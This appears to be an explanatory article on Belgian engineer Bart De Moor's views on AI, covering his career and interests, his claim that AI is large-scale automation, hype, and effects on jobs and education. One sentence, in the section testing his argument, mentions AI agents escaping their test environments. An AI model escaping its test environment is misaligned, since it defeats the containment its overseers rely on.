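# Bart De Moor on the promise and risks of artificial intelligence

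## Who Bart De Moor is and where these views were stated

Bart De Moor (born 1960) is a Belgian engineer and applied mathematician at KU Leuven, a university in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. Flanders runs its own research and innovation policy, and De Moor has been involved in that policy since the early 1990s. He helped design the artificial intelligence programme that the Flemish government started in 2019, and he has coordinated it with others since. He speaks publicly about AI as someone who builds such systems, advises governments on them and has business ties to companies that sell them.

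### The engineering

According to KU Leuven's *Biography*, De Moor's own web page, he works in mathematical engineering, covering numerical linear algebra (solving large systems of equations by computer), algebraic geometry, control, optimisation and machine learning. He has guided more than 91 doctoral students, co-written more than 400 papers, and holds an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council. The page dates his doctorate to 1983, which is probably a mistake, because Academia Europaea's *Bart De Moor*, a profile from the European academy of scholars, lists a master's degree in 1983 and the doctorate in 1988.

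Much of what De Moor says about AI relies on the idea of feedback, which means comparing a measured value with a desired one and acting on the difference. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the boiler on when its sensor reads 18 and off when it reads 20. If someone opens a window, the reading drops and the boiler comes back on, even though the thermostat can't detect windows. *AI in Vlaanderen* ("AI in Flanders"), by De Moor, De Vos and colleagues, illustrates feedback with older devices, including the flush mechanism of a toilet and James Watt's governor, a pair of spinning balls that kept a steam engine at constant speed.

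Control engineering is the discipline of making a system hold or reach a target by measuring and correcting it, as a thermostat does. Controlling a river this way takes far more mathematics. After the Demer, in eastern Flanders, flooded in 1998 and caused more than 16 million euros of damage, De Moor's group worked on preventing another flood with model predictive control. The controller uses a mathematical model of the river to calculate the water levels that different gate settings would produce over the coming hours. It picks the best plan, carries out only the first step, then measures again and recalculates. *Impact of AI on research, education, innovation at research universities* (De Moor, 2023) describes both this project and one at a urea plant in Brunsbüttel, Germany, where the same family of methods kept production steady and as high as the plant's limits allowed.

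Machine learning methods improve at a task by adjusting the numbers in a model to fit data. In another project, the group set out to forecast a household's electricity use one day ahead from smart-meter readings taken every 15 minutes. The model makes a forecast, and the algorithm compares it with the meter readings and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the engineers test the model on days it has not yet processed. Control engineers had long used a similar method, called "system identification", to estimate models of factories or rivers from measurements, so De Moor came to AI from a field that already used much of the same mathematics.

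Generative AI refers to machine-learning systems, such as ChatGPT, that produce text, images or code. In *How is Flanders doing in AI?*, a talk in the Flemish city of Hasselt, De Moor (2023) explained the parts of a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT. The first part cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The next turns each token and its position into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms those lists repeatedly, extracting more information about the language each time, and a final step converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. De Moor said such a model has roughly 200 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

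### Ministers' offices and the Flemish AI programme

De Moor has served three times as head of a Belgian minister's cabinet, or personal staff of advisers, a role similar to chief of staff. KU Leuven dates the terms to 1991–1992, 1994–1999 and 2006–2008, for ministers of science and of socio-economic policy. Academia Europaea names the politicians as Demeester and Martens in the federal government, Demeester and Van den Brande in the Flemish government, and later Yves Leterme, who was then minister-president of Flanders. It dates the Leterme post to 2005–2007. From 2009 De Moor was KU Leuven's vice-rector for international policy, for three or four years depending on the source.

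The AI programme came out of this combination of laboratory and government work. According to the Flemish department for economy, science and innovation (EWI, 2024), it is meant to speed up the digitalisation of companies, and their adoption of AI in particular. It costs 32 million euros a year, which covers research, subsidies for companies, and supporting work on training, ethics and public outreach. The research is meant to be strategic and basic, producing new knowledge in areas where Flanders is already strong and companies have a demand for it. In Hasselt, De Moor counted 40 research groups and 90 professors involved in it.

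De Moor has a large but not exclusive role in the programme. The *Biography* calls him "one of the architects and coordinators". KU Leuven's *Policy Work of Bart De Moor*, another of his own pages, calls him "scientific architect and coordinator" and dates the role from 2018, a year before the government approved the plan, which would fit a period of design work. He also appears to do research in the programme, since an organisation chart he showed in Hasselt lists him among nine researchers in its data-science line. When De Moor reports that the programme is going well, he is judging work he helped plan and still takes part in.

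### Interests that bear on the views

Several of De Moor's other posts give him a stake in how much Flanders buys AI, teaches it and supplies it with data. The table shows when he took up each post and the latest date on which one of his own pages listed it.

| Post | Since | Still listed in |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator, Flemish AI programme | 2018 or 2019 | September 2025 |
| Chair, Flemish AI Academy (VAIA) | 2020 | September 2025 |
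| Chair, Capricorn Digital Growth Fund | 2018 or 2020 | September 2025 |
| Chair, athumi | 2023 | September 2024 |
| Full professor, KU Leuven | not given | September 2024 |

No document from 2026 confirms that De Moor holds any of these posts or reports that he has left one. Even the professorship is somewhat uncertain, because he turns 66 in 2026 and many Belgian professors have become emeritus by that age.

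The Capricorn fund is the most plainly commercial of these ties. It is a venture capital fund that buys stakes in young companies and profits if they grow, and enthusiasm about digital technology tends to raise the value of such stakes. *Policy Work* lists both 2018 and 2020 as the start of the chairmanship, and adds a seat on the advisory committee of a sister fund for health technology. De Moor does not state on his pages whether he has his own money in either fund.

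De Moor's work also led to spin-offs, companies set up to sell the results of university research. The *Biography* counts ten, half of them in health and half in industry. Academia Europaea listed eight in 2023: IPCOS, TMLeuven, Trendminer, Cartagenia, Ugentec, Lindacare, Aspect Analytics and Timeseer.ai. Software AG bought Trendminer, Agilent bought Cartagenia, and Summa bought Ugentec in 2022. Neither biography gives De Moor's past or present shareholdings, so the size of his financial interest is unknown.

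De Moor's two remaining chairs, at the AI Academy and Athumi, are relevant to particular opinions of his. The AI Academy organises courses and lifelong learning, and would gain from any policy that calls for more of them. Athumi, the Flemish "data utility company", dates from 2022, and De Moor signed the foreword of its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024), as chair of the board. KVAB's *AI as an agent of change* (2023), the programme of a symposium at the Royal Flemish Academy of Belgium for Science and the Arts, includes a summary of De Moor's talk. It describes Athumi's task as building personal data vaults, through which data should flow smoothly between businesses, public administrations and citizens. The chair of such a company has a professional reason to want data sharing to be easy, which is relevant to De Moor's views on privacy law.

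De Moor is fairly open about most of this. His title slides in Dublin and Hasselt list his programme and athumi roles, the academy's symposium page adds the AI Academy, and *AI in Vlaanderen* opens with a notice that all five authors work in parts of the Flemish programme. None of the four mentions his Capricorn chairmanship, but his own web pages do, so the omission looks more like habit than concealment.

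These ties all give De Moor an interest in more AI research, more training and wider use, which is a reason to discount his optimism somewhat. They are also a reason to take his doubts about hype more seriously than the same doubts from someone with nothing to lose by expressing them.

### The statements, in order of date

These are the main occasions on which De Moor has spoken or written publicly about AI. He is the sole author or speaker unless the entry lists other names.

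- 2019: a lecture for the security company Securitas.
- 2022 or 2023: the essay *AI in Vlaanderen*, with Maarten De Vos and Celine Vens of KU Leuven and Ann Nowé and Rob Heyman of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel.
- Probably 8 June 2023: a hearing on AI in the Flemish Parliament, where De Moor presented the AI Academy.
- 17 November 2023: a talk in Dublin to the rectors of LERU, a league of European research universities.
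- 20 November 2023: a talk at the academy's symposium in Brussels, for researchers, artists, policymakers and the public.
- 21 November 2023: a talk to a reading society in Hasselt.
- December 2023: the essay "Hoe doet Vlaanderen het op het gebied van AI?" ("How is Flanders doing in AI?"), in a report of the same academy.
- 15 January 2024: a talk on sixteenth-century Franco-Flemish polyphony and present-day AI.
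- 21 August 2024: a guest appearance on inControl, a podcast about control engineering.
- 24 October 2024: a talk on smart electricity grids at a Siemens conference.
- 5 March 2025: a talk entitled "AI als nieuwe systeemtechnologie" ("AI as a new system technology").

KU Leuven's *10 Most Recent Talks*, De Moor's own list, dates the parliamentary hearing to 6 August 2023. That was a Sunday in the middle of the summer recess, so the day and month may have been swapped, which would make the correct date 8 June.

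The date of *AI in Vlaanderen* is less certain. De Moor's research group numbered it 23-30 in its series of reports, which points to 2023, but it is unclear which journal or book, if any, published it. The text cites a newspaper article from July 2022 and never mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, so most of it was probably written in the second half of 2022. The date matters because De Moor seems to have worked out the essay before generative AI became widely known. It is the longest statement of his views on AI, including the proposal to read AI as "assisted intelligence" and the account of society's democratic, legal and ethical deficits.

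The joint essay also has five authors, and readers can't tell who wrote which sentence. De Moor has clearly adopted some of it as his own. The idea of AI as a "system technology", one that spreads through all of society and stays, reappears in the KVAB summary of the November 2023 talk and in the title of the March 2025 talk. It is safer to credit opinions found only in the essay to De Moor and colleagues.

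The talks survive mostly as slides, which are imperfect evidence of De Moor's views. In both the Dublin and the Hasselt sets, a slide has the line "Emotionality ? (Self-)consciousness ?" under the definition of artificial intelligence, and the question marks make it unclear what De Moor said on the subject. The words on the slides are also not always De Moor's, since some slides reproduce other people's text, such as a *Nature* item about a coming AI revolution in medicine. The two sets overlap heavily and give the same definitions word for word. The three talks, given in five days in Dublin, Brussels and Hasselt, should count as closer to one statement than to three.

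The academy essay of December 2023, at most four pages long, is a better guide to De Moor's views because it is continuous prose under De Moor's name alone. In *AI als aanjager van verandering*, Nowotny, Van Hoyweghen and Vandewalle (2023) put it under the reactions of policymakers, next to a speech by Lucilla Sioli of the European Commission, while other KU Leuven professors such as Yves Moreau and Johan Wagemans appear among the experts. The placement is reasonable because De Moor was there to account for a government programme.

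The eleven items are De Moor's own essays, lectures and slides, apart from the hearing and the podcast, where others were there to ask questions. They include no press interviews, for example with the newspapers *De Standaard* and *De Tijd*, the weekly *Knack*, the public broadcaster VRT or KU Leuven's magazine *Campuskrant*. Such interviews may well exist, since KU Leuven lists De Moor as a regular guest on national radio and television since 2002, without naming a programme or a date. In the items here, De Moor mostly chose the topics himself, usually for audiences that wanted to hear about science or Flemish policy. If he doesn't address a question such as human extinction, that may be because nobody asked him about it.

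## What De Moor thinks AI is, and what is hype

De Moor thinks that most of what people call artificial intelligence is automation on a very large scale, and that the name promises too much. He explains this view most fully in *AI in Vlaanderen*, where he and his colleagues write that they want to temper expectations that have risen too high, but still expect AI to become a system technology that will change society drastically.

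### The argument that AI is automation

De Moor and colleagues admit that nobody has a complete scientific theory of intelligence, which makes any talk of artificial intelligence speculative. They give examples of clever behaviour that seems to need no understanding. Termites evolved to build towers metres high with a kind of air conditioning, as countless variations arose over thousands of generations and the worse ones disappeared. Ducks fly in a V because each bird saves effort in the slipstream of the one ahead. A dog may learn to fetch a stick through rewards. Engineers have borrowed these ideas for evolutionary algorithms, methods that minimise a quantity, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward and penalty.

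Machines can also pursue a goal without understanding it. A toilet cistern shuts off its own water supply when it is full, Watt's governor holds a steam engine at a constant speed, and power steering adds force when the driver turns the wheel. The essay asks whether each device is intelligent and answers "of course not" each time. All three work by feedback, as a thermostat does. An engineer built the goal into each design, along with a mathematical model of what the device controls.

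According to De Moor and colleagues, today's AI still learns, minimises an objective function (the quantity that an algorithm is set to make as small or as large as possible) and automates a task, but with far more data and computing power than older machines had. Their examples include language models and software that turns a family photo into a painting in the style of Van Gogh. They describe these as a new kind of automation that can pleasantly surprise people, but say they are not intelligent. They add that a newborn foal is still many times more "intelligent" than the most advanced Tesla.

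The hardest case for this argument is AlphaFold, a system from the company DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. A protein's shape determines what it does and which medicines can attach to it. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, from almost every known organism. De Moor and colleagues concede that people could never have done this themselves, but they attribute the breakthrough to far-reaching algorithmic automation rather than to intelligence.

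They therefore regard the name "artificial intelligence" as wishful thinking and suggest that the A stand for "assisted" or "augmented" instead. Assisted intelligence would help people make decisions and take over tedious, repetitive work. Augmented intelligence would combine many sources of data so that people can decide on better evidence. One of their examples of assisted intelligence, an exoskeleton for people with disabilities, fits the term a little awkwardly because it mainly assists muscles.

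De Moor kept the idea after ChatGPT appeared. He opens his December 2023 essay, in the report by Nowotny and colleagues, by remarking that AI is perhaps better described as "assisting intelligence". The change from "assisted" to "assisting" may be accidental, but it matters a little because it seems to shift the intelligence from the person to the machine.

### What it means to minimise an objective function

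A very small example shows what the algorithm does. Suppose a program has two data points, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and must find a rule that predicts the second number, y, from the first, x. An engineer decides that the rule will have the form y = wx and leaves the number w for the program to find. The engineer also chooses the objective function, here the sum of the squared errors:

E(w) = (w − 2)² + (2w − 4)² = 5(w − 2)²

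The program starts at w = 0. It predicts 0 for both points and misses by 2 and 4, for a squared error of 4 + 16 = 20. The slope of the error is 10(w − 2), which is −20 at the starting point. A negative slope means that a larger w would reduce the error. The program multiplies the slope by a step size of 0.05 and subtracts the result from w, which gives 0 − (−1) = 1. It then repeats these steps from w = 1.

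| Step | w | Error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | −10 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | −5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.31 | −2.5 |

Each step halves the distance to w = 2, the value that fits both points exactly. The program finds the rule "double it" without a concept of doubling. The engineer's choices still matter, because with a step size of 0.2, w would alternate between 0 and 4 forever.

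A neural network adjusts billions of numbers in much the same way. De Moor headed one of his slides in Hasselt "Universal approximation", after the mathematical result that a large enough neural network can come as close as one likes to any continuous function over a limited range. The result guarantees that suitable numbers exist, but not that training will find them. With many numbers to adjust, the error can have several valleys, and a program that only steps downhill may stop in one that isn't the deepest.

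De Moor works on this problem himself. His August 2024 interview on the inControl podcast (*ep26*) links to his paper "Least squares realization of LTI models is an eigenvalue problem". Eigenvalue problems are standard in linear algebra, so for that family of models he can look directly for the one with the smallest error instead of reducing the error step by step.

De Moor and colleagues also compare minimisation in AI with physics, where systems tend towards a minimum of potential energy. The comparison helps in picturing how w settles at 2, much as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. But a person chose to minimise the squared error and could have chosen something else, whereas the ball rolls because of gravity.

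### Hype and the demand-articulation paradox

In the December 2023 essay, De Moor warns that potential users often expect miracle solutions. He writes that current AI can't provide them, and that in many cases future AI won't either. He gives no example of such a solution, so nobody can check the forecast.

The warning came from his experience with the Flemish AI programme. While designing its first research phase, he and the other organisers found that every potential user they spoke to saw an urgent need for more AI, but often could not say what problem it should solve. De Moor calls this the demand-articulation paradox. He attributes it to vocabulary, because "AI" covers many different problems and methods and users lack the technical terms to be more specific.

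The fitting example shows why this is a practical obstacle. A hospital that asks for "AI in intensive care" hasn't told an engineer what error to minimise. If it asks for an hourly forecast of which patients will need a ventilator within six hours, the engineer knows what to predict and how to count the errors.

De Moor does not say how many users had this difficulty, but some survey evidence supports him. De Moor and colleagues cite the AI barometer, which tracks AI use in Flemish companies for the regional government, and report that inability to estimate AI's potential and financial return is an important obstacle. De Moor's remedies include courses from the AI Academy (which he chairs), advice from the agency that subsidises companies, and more than 30 demonstration projects. Chatbots have probably reduced the vocabulary problem since then, because a user can now describe a task in ordinary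 Dutch, though the user still has to decide what would count as a good result.

De Moor has also shown audiences where AI fell short in his own programme. A slide he used in both Dublin and Hasselt deals with the local electricity grid, where the operator doesn't always know which cable feeds which house. According to the slide, the methods used in the first phase each relied on a single type of data, such as meter voltages, and were "structurally beaten by energy experts". The plan for the next phase is a good example of assisted intelligence, because it was to imitate how experts combine different kinds of evidence and to keep a person involved in decisions about the grid.

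### Explanation, consciousness and ChatGPT

De Moor's doubts extend to the specialists. In the 2019 lecture for Securitas, he remarked that a real understanding of how AI works is missing. He and his colleagues later listed this gap among the field's open problems, which include how and why algorithms arrive at particular solutions and how people can interpret, explain and justify them. This was less of a problem for older AI, such as the expert systems popular in the 1990s. Those systems mostly used rules of the form "if this, then that", which engineers compiled by interviewing specialists. They could show the reasoning behind a conclusion, whereas a neural network has no such list of rules to show.

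Engineers can partly explain a model's output. In Hasselt, De Moor showed a model by the KU Leuven researcher K. Theodorakos that forecasts electricity use and ranks its inputs with a method called SHAP. SHAP measures how much a forecast changes when the model gains one input, such as the temperature, and averages that change over the possible combinations of the other inputs. This shows an engineer which inputs mattered most, but not why the network combined them as it did.

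De Moor and colleagues mostly ask questions about consciousness. They wonder whether it is a feedback loop that refers to itself, as when a baby at a mirror touches her own nose and becomes aware of herself. They also mention that it might arise from the interaction of billions of neurons, or from quantum effects in tiny tubes inside the brain, as the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed. They expect no answer soon, and illustrate this with the Google engineer who lost his job after insisting that one of the company's chatbots showed signs of consciousness. The anecdote proves little, because an employer's decision isn't evidence of whether a chatbot is conscious. If nobody knows what consciousness is, neither the engineer nor anyone certain he was wrong has a good basis for that certainty.

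De Moor seems to have left open whether machines could one day understand. In *Artificial Intelligence Fact or Fiction?*, an undated seminar, and in the Dublin and Hasselt talks, he used a chart of computing power that marks tasks such as bookkeeping, audio, video and 3D games, and includes the label "'Understand' ?". The chart at least raises the possibility that understanding requires only more computing power, although the quotation marks and the question mark suggest that he wasn't convinced.

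De Moor's recorded opinions on ChatGPT are brief. Neither *AI in Vlaanderen* nor the December 2023 essay mentions it, and the outline of the almost two-hour podcast interview has no chapter on it. The main evidence is one slide from Hasselt, where he listed writing, learning and efficiency as uses, and bias, ethics, domain knowledge, privacy and language as problems. The slide has no further details, so "language" could mean poor Dutch, for example, or something else. The next slide has the text of a short video message in Dutch and Italian. The speaker, whom the slide doesn't identify, tells the family that they no longer need Italian lessons because software can translate their speech and adapt their mouth movements to it, and calls this very impressive.

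Several bolder statements in the talks, such as the *Nature* item on medicine, come from other people. The claim that a detector catches ChatGPT-written papers "with unprecedented accuracy" appears in quotation marks, like a headline. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote that AI's potential in science is far from realised. De Moor evidently found these statements worth discussing, but he didn't necessarily agree with them.

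### Testing the argument

The weak step in the automation argument is inferring that AI lacks intelligence because it shares ingredients with simpler automated systems. De Moor and colleagues themselves call the human being perhaps the most impressive automated system of all. Hundreds of feedback loops keep the body at a constant temperature, fight off viruses, and keep a cyclist upright when a rival elbows them in a sprint. If feedback loops ruled out intelligence, people wouldn't be intelligent either. The cistern shows that something can pursue a goal without intelligence, but not whether a vastly larger system with similar parts has any.

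The lack of a theory of intelligence doesn't make the argument work. In the essay's examples, people built bridges before Newton, and the Wright brothers flew before anyone fully understood aerodynamics. Engineers might likewise build something intelligent before anyone can define intelligence. Without a definition, "of course not" is a much less safe answer about a language model than about a cistern.

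So the argument needs some relevant difference between brains and AI. De Moor and colleagues note that brains use analogue electrochemical signals while computers are digital. That is true, but different mechanisms can produce the same ability, as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The foal example isn't much help either, because the foal probably owes its early skills to evolution. They describe the feats of ants, wasps and termites as genetically preprogrammed, and preprogramming is one of their reasons for doubting AI's autonomy.

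Their claim about learning is more serious. They write that human brains have "learned to learn", whereas developers must still program AI systems from the top down. Taken literally, the claim about programming was already wrong in 2022. In the fitting example, a person chose the form of the rule, the error and the step size, but the program found w = 2. Developers of a language model choose its design, data and objective, but nobody writes down the rules of Dutch grammar for it. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well, and later rounds reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

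Other Belgian researchers describe machine learning in this way. Ernst, Louppe and Pirenne, in slides for a talk on AI, quote the computer scientist Christopher Bishop's prediction that, after forty years of programming computers, people will spend the next forty training them. One of De Moor's slides in Dublin reproduces a *Nature* comment by Brooks Hanson and colleagues, who write that such methods get better at finding patterns without explicit programming. A milder version of De Moor's claim does hold, because people still decide what a system should optimise and what data it learns from.

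The claim that AI hasn't learned to learn is now only partly right. Given a few examples of an invented code in a prompt, a language model can often decode the next message, even though its parameters stay the same. In that sense it has learned how to pick up a new task. But the model usually loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless the software stores it, whereas a brain keeps changing as it is used.

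Newer definitions of AI also reflect the difference between fixed and learned rules. De Moor and colleagues criticised a European expert group's definition as almost meaningless, because parts of it, such as acting on the environment to reach a goal, fit much older machines. In *The Future of AI*, De Bie (2025) showed a later definition, under which an AI system "infers" from its input how to produce predictions, content or decisions. That wording arguably excludes a cistern, because its designer fixed its response in advance.

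The mathematics of 2026 is a harder test than anything available when the essay was written. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved blowup without an outside force, with heavy help from AI. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (Terence Tao, November 2026) reports that this proof also has a version that a computer can check.

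De Moor could give the same answer as for AlphaFold and call this automation. That would still be a reasonable description of the machinery, since training still means minimising or maximising an objective function. But if automation includes solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics, we can no longer use the label to infer what AI can't do or to justify low expectations.

The Brussels mathematician Ann Dooms gives a better defence of human intelligence in an interview that her university, VUB, published for the start of the 2026–2027 academic year. Dooms admits that she didn't expect AI to come this far so quickly. She argues that it excels at combining existing knowledge but largely stays within the structures on which it trained, while people ask new questions and invent new structures. The Navier–Stokes result partly fits this view, because people had posed the problem. The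 origin of the method is disputed. Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. It is hard to tell how long Dooms's distinction will last, because she is describing current systems, not a proven limit.

Dooms also observes that a computer-generated proof can be correct without anyone understanding why it works. This is close to De Moor's 2019 complaint, which has probably held up better than his other sceptical claims. Similarly, Dooms (2026), in *Laten we stoppen met de AI-agents menselijk gedrag toe te bedelen* ("Let's stop attributing human behaviour to AI agents"), calls AI agents' escapes from their test environments serious design errors rather than human behaviour, which would not make them less dangerous.

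"Assisted intelligence" still describes many systems well, including the grid software that helps an operator decide. It describes the 10,000 agents less well, and it leaves out some of De Moor's own programme. In the report by Nowotny and colleagues, he describes a research line called Situated AI, in which semi-autonomous or autonomous systems work with each other and with people in real time. "Assisted intelligence" is more convincing as a description of how De Moor would like people to use AI than as a definition of AI.

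## What AI will change: science, industry, jobs and education

De Moor expects AI to change society drastically, and he bases this mostly on history. He groups AI with steam, electricity, cars, computers and the internet, and calls it the newest "system technology", one that spreads through all of society and stays.

### AI as a system technology

The term comes from *Opgave AI: de nieuwe systeemtechnologie* ("Mission AI: the new system technology"), a 2021 report by the WRR, a scientific council that advises the Dutch government. De Moor credits the council in his December 2023 essay, in the report by Nowotny and colleagues, and calls its study impressive.

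De Moor says that each system technology builds on earlier ones. The web needed computers, software and a worldwide communications network, all of which need electricity. AI adds another layer, which also needs huge amounts of data, as well as energy that people too often take for granted. System technologies bring benefits, but also nuisance and risk, some of it unforeseen. De Moor concludes that governments must get involved, and adds that new technologies often give them a chance to levy new taxes.

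De Moor and colleagues describe the process as a loop between science and engineering. James Watt improved the steam engine long before anyone could explain how it worked. Steam engines then gave scientists a reason to work out thermodynamics, which helped engineers design better engines. The chronology is sometimes wrong. In one passage, they write that transistor computers built on discoveries from particle accelerators, but in another they correctly place transistors in computers well before physicists completed their standard theory of particles. The general point still holds, because the transistor did depend on quantum theory.

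They hope that this gradual history will temper expectations of AI. But they also write that system technologies increasingly accelerate one another, and they expect AI to speed up science and engineering in every field. If that's right, AI's gradual history is a poor reason to expect modest change. One of De Moor's slides in Dublin shows computing power doubling every 18 months. Hardly anyone would notice the monthly growth of about 4%, but it multiplies computing power by about 100 in ten years.

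Some of their own hopes are also ambitious. They suggest that AI could help physicists by searching petabytes of data for experimental proof of a "Grand Unified Theory", a single theory of three of nature's basic forces.

De Roo, Van Rompuy and colleagues (2026), five members of the Flemish Parliament, discuss the "productivity paradox" in their *Conceptnota voor nieuwe regelgeving* ("Concept note for new regulation"). The internet transformed how people worked and traded, but productivity statistics barely moved at the time. AI may follow the same pattern, which is a reason to be patient about economic gains. Companies are nonetheless adopting AI quickly. According to the Flemish AI barometer, 58.8% of companies used at least one AI technology in 2025, up from 32.1% in 2023. Of those users, 40% reported lower costs and 35.5% saw no effect on their competitiveness.

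### Promised uses in science and industry

In Dublin, De Moor said that scientists used to start with a hypothesis and look for data to check it, but now they often have the data first and ask which hypotheses they can check. This is an opportunity, but it makes chance findings more likely. A researcher who tests 100 false hypotheses, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, should expect about five apparent discoveries. The remedy is to check each one on new data.

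The electricity grid is the most developed of De Moor's examples. His group's day-ahead forecasts for households use a type of neural network called NARX, which has this general form:

y(t) = f(y(t−1), …, y(t−p), u(t−1), …, u(t−q))

Here y is the household's consumption in a quarter of an hour, u is outside information such as the temperature, and f is the function that the network learns. A day has 96 quarter-hours. To forecast as far ahead as tomorrow evening, such a model can use its own forecasts as if they were meter readings, but then an early mistake can affect every later forecast.

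The group also wants to simulate the local grid of a whole country for a year ahead. A year contains 35,040 quarter-hours, so simulating millions of homes takes a great deal of computing. The group therefore sorts similar days into clusters and simulates only one representative day from each. With 12 such days, for example, the computer would calculate 1,152 quarter-hours per household, about 3% of the total. The risk is that the simulation leaves out an unusual day, such as the one with the coldest evening of the year, when every heat pump is running and a cable may overload.

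Another project, "Digital Twin Cardio", aims to fit heart treatment to the individual patient. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular object, here a patient's heart. It would combine different kinds of data, which could include scans, heart rhythms and blood tests, to predict how the disease will develop, and would update the prediction as new results arrive. A doctor could then choose a treatment that suits the patient at that time, instead of relying on what works for the average patient. The approach resembles De Moor's river controller, but hearts are harder to model, partly because doctors can't measure them every few minutes for years. According to another of the Dublin slides, medical demonstration projects have often been isolated, and it remains unclear how easily their lessons apply to other clinical questions.

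The third example is the transcription of old manuscripts. A model is trained on images of handwriting that specialists have already transcribed, and then drafts transcriptions of new pages. Historians still have to correct the drafts, but they can search thousands of pages for a name instead of reading them all. The Flemish programme planned to use such methods to reconstruct life at the old university of Leuven, alongside work on polyphonic music and the acoustics of historic buildings. This fits De Moor's idea of assisted intelligence very well, since the software does the tedious part and a mistake rarely hurts anyone.

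The heart and manuscript projects were plans for 2024–2028 when De Moor presented them, so his slides describe the researchers' goals rather than their results.

### Jobs and creative destruction

De Moor and colleagues use the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of "creative destruction" to describe how new technology eliminates some jobs and creates others elsewhere. Children used to monitor the pressure of steam engines and adjust it by turning valves. Watt's governor ended that work, but companies sprang up to make governors. Robots replaced workers on assembly lines, but people have to build the robots. Banks employ fewer counter clerks, and machines may eventually take over round-the-clock monitoring in intensive care, but people have to develop the software. De Moor and colleagues write that the best protection for affected workers is the ability to learn new knowledge and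 skills throughout life.

The examples show that new jobs appear, but not how many, or who gets them. A 55-year-old bank clerk is unlikely to become a software developer, and building a robot may take far fewer people than the robot replaces. Still, the optimistic view has been right in the past. Vincent Ginis, a professor of mathematics, physics and AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), agrees in a VUB interview, apparently from 2025, that creative destruction has so far always ended well, with local and temporary shocks and rising prosperity in the long run.

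Ginis doubts that the pattern will hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that does any cognitive task behind a screen at least as well as a person. He thinks AGI has in practice already arrived. He argues that earlier industrial revolutions automated tasks, whereas AGI "is about automating the person performing the task".

This is a serious problem for De Moor's argument. People had to build every governor, but an AI system can write software, including software for AI. Writing software is the work that De Moor and colleagues expected to replace jobs at the bank counter. Creative destruction protects employment only if people remain better or cheaper than machines at enough of the new work. Retraining depends on the same condition, because a course helps little if AI learns the new job before the worker finishes it.

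Even then, total employment depends on demand. Ginis gave the example of a baker who can bake a hundred times more bread but runs out of customers. The number of workers needed is the output people want divided by the output per worker. If AI doubles what each employee produces and customers want only 20% more, the employer needs 1.2 ÷ 2, or 60%, of the old staff. With the same doubling, if customers want three times as much, the employer needs 150%. Ginis didn't know which case software would resemble. He expected people to keep the work that involves understanding context, coordinating with others and taking responsibility. He also thought nurses and plumbers were in a good position, which makes De Moor's intensive-care example look less typical than the bank counter.

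The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how quickly AI is learning to do paid work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

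The best agent still fails on most projects, and clients must be able to tell the good results from the bad. A freelance project also has a clear description and an end, unlike most jobs. But the result makes it hard to assume that people will do the new digital work just because it is new.

Evidence from the Belgian labour market is less alarming so far. De Roo and colleagues cite a 2026 report in which Belgium's High Council for Employment found that AI was already shifting tasks and jobs, but also creating work, such as training AI systems and monitoring their decisions. The balance varied greatly between occupations, and the council expected negative effects to become visible only in the longer term. These findings are compatible with both De Moor's view and Ginis's, because the two mainly disagree about what happens later.

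Productivity forecasts also leave the question unresolved. The same members of parliament cite European Central Bank simulations in which AI raises productivity by 3.5% over ten years, and a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu of at most 0.71%. Gains that small would be hard to reconcile with mass replacement of workers. However, the members note that there is still little research on how AI agents, which carry out whole chains of actions by themselves, affect productivity.

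In 2021 the Flemish social and economic council also spoke of creative destruction. The general view then was that people with little schooling were the most vulnerable and that a higher diploma offered the best protection. De Roo and colleagues now worry more about highly educated office workers and young people looking for a first job. They want a labour-market barometer for AI, which would at least show sooner whether they are right.

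### Subscriptions instead of diplomas

De Moor and colleagues argue that what people learn for a degree will no longer stay valid for a whole career, so they need "subscriptions" to further training instead of one-off diplomas. A nurse might return every few years to learn how to use and question new monitoring software. De Moor and colleagues also want continuing attention to science, technology, engineering, the arts and mathematics, where "arts" stands for human and artistic creativity. They concede that Flanders would first have to build an infrastructure for lifelong learning.

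The proposal makes sense even if AI advances much faster than they expected, because knowledge would then become outdated sooner. But they don't explain who would pay for the subscription or give employees time off to use it. The proposal also does less for people who have never had a job. De Roo and colleagues propose stronger internships and traineeships, which help this group more directly.

De Moor and colleagues also want more AI graduates. They counted more than 1,000 AI vacancies in Flanders and Brussels, and wrote that too few students specialised in the subject. KU Leuven's advanced master's in AI was the exception, with more than 300 graduates a year, many of them international. Other AI specialisations were part of engineering or computer science degrees and attracted mostly men. The Netherlands had a better gender balance, perhaps because its universities offered separate degrees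 in AI.

Those vacancies date from about 2022, and AI now does much of the programming that junior specialists used to do. The shortage may have shifted to people who know a field such as medicine or logistics and can judge what AI produces in it. Ginis goes further and advises students to choose whatever interests them most, even art history. He expects education to return to the older aim of developing the person.

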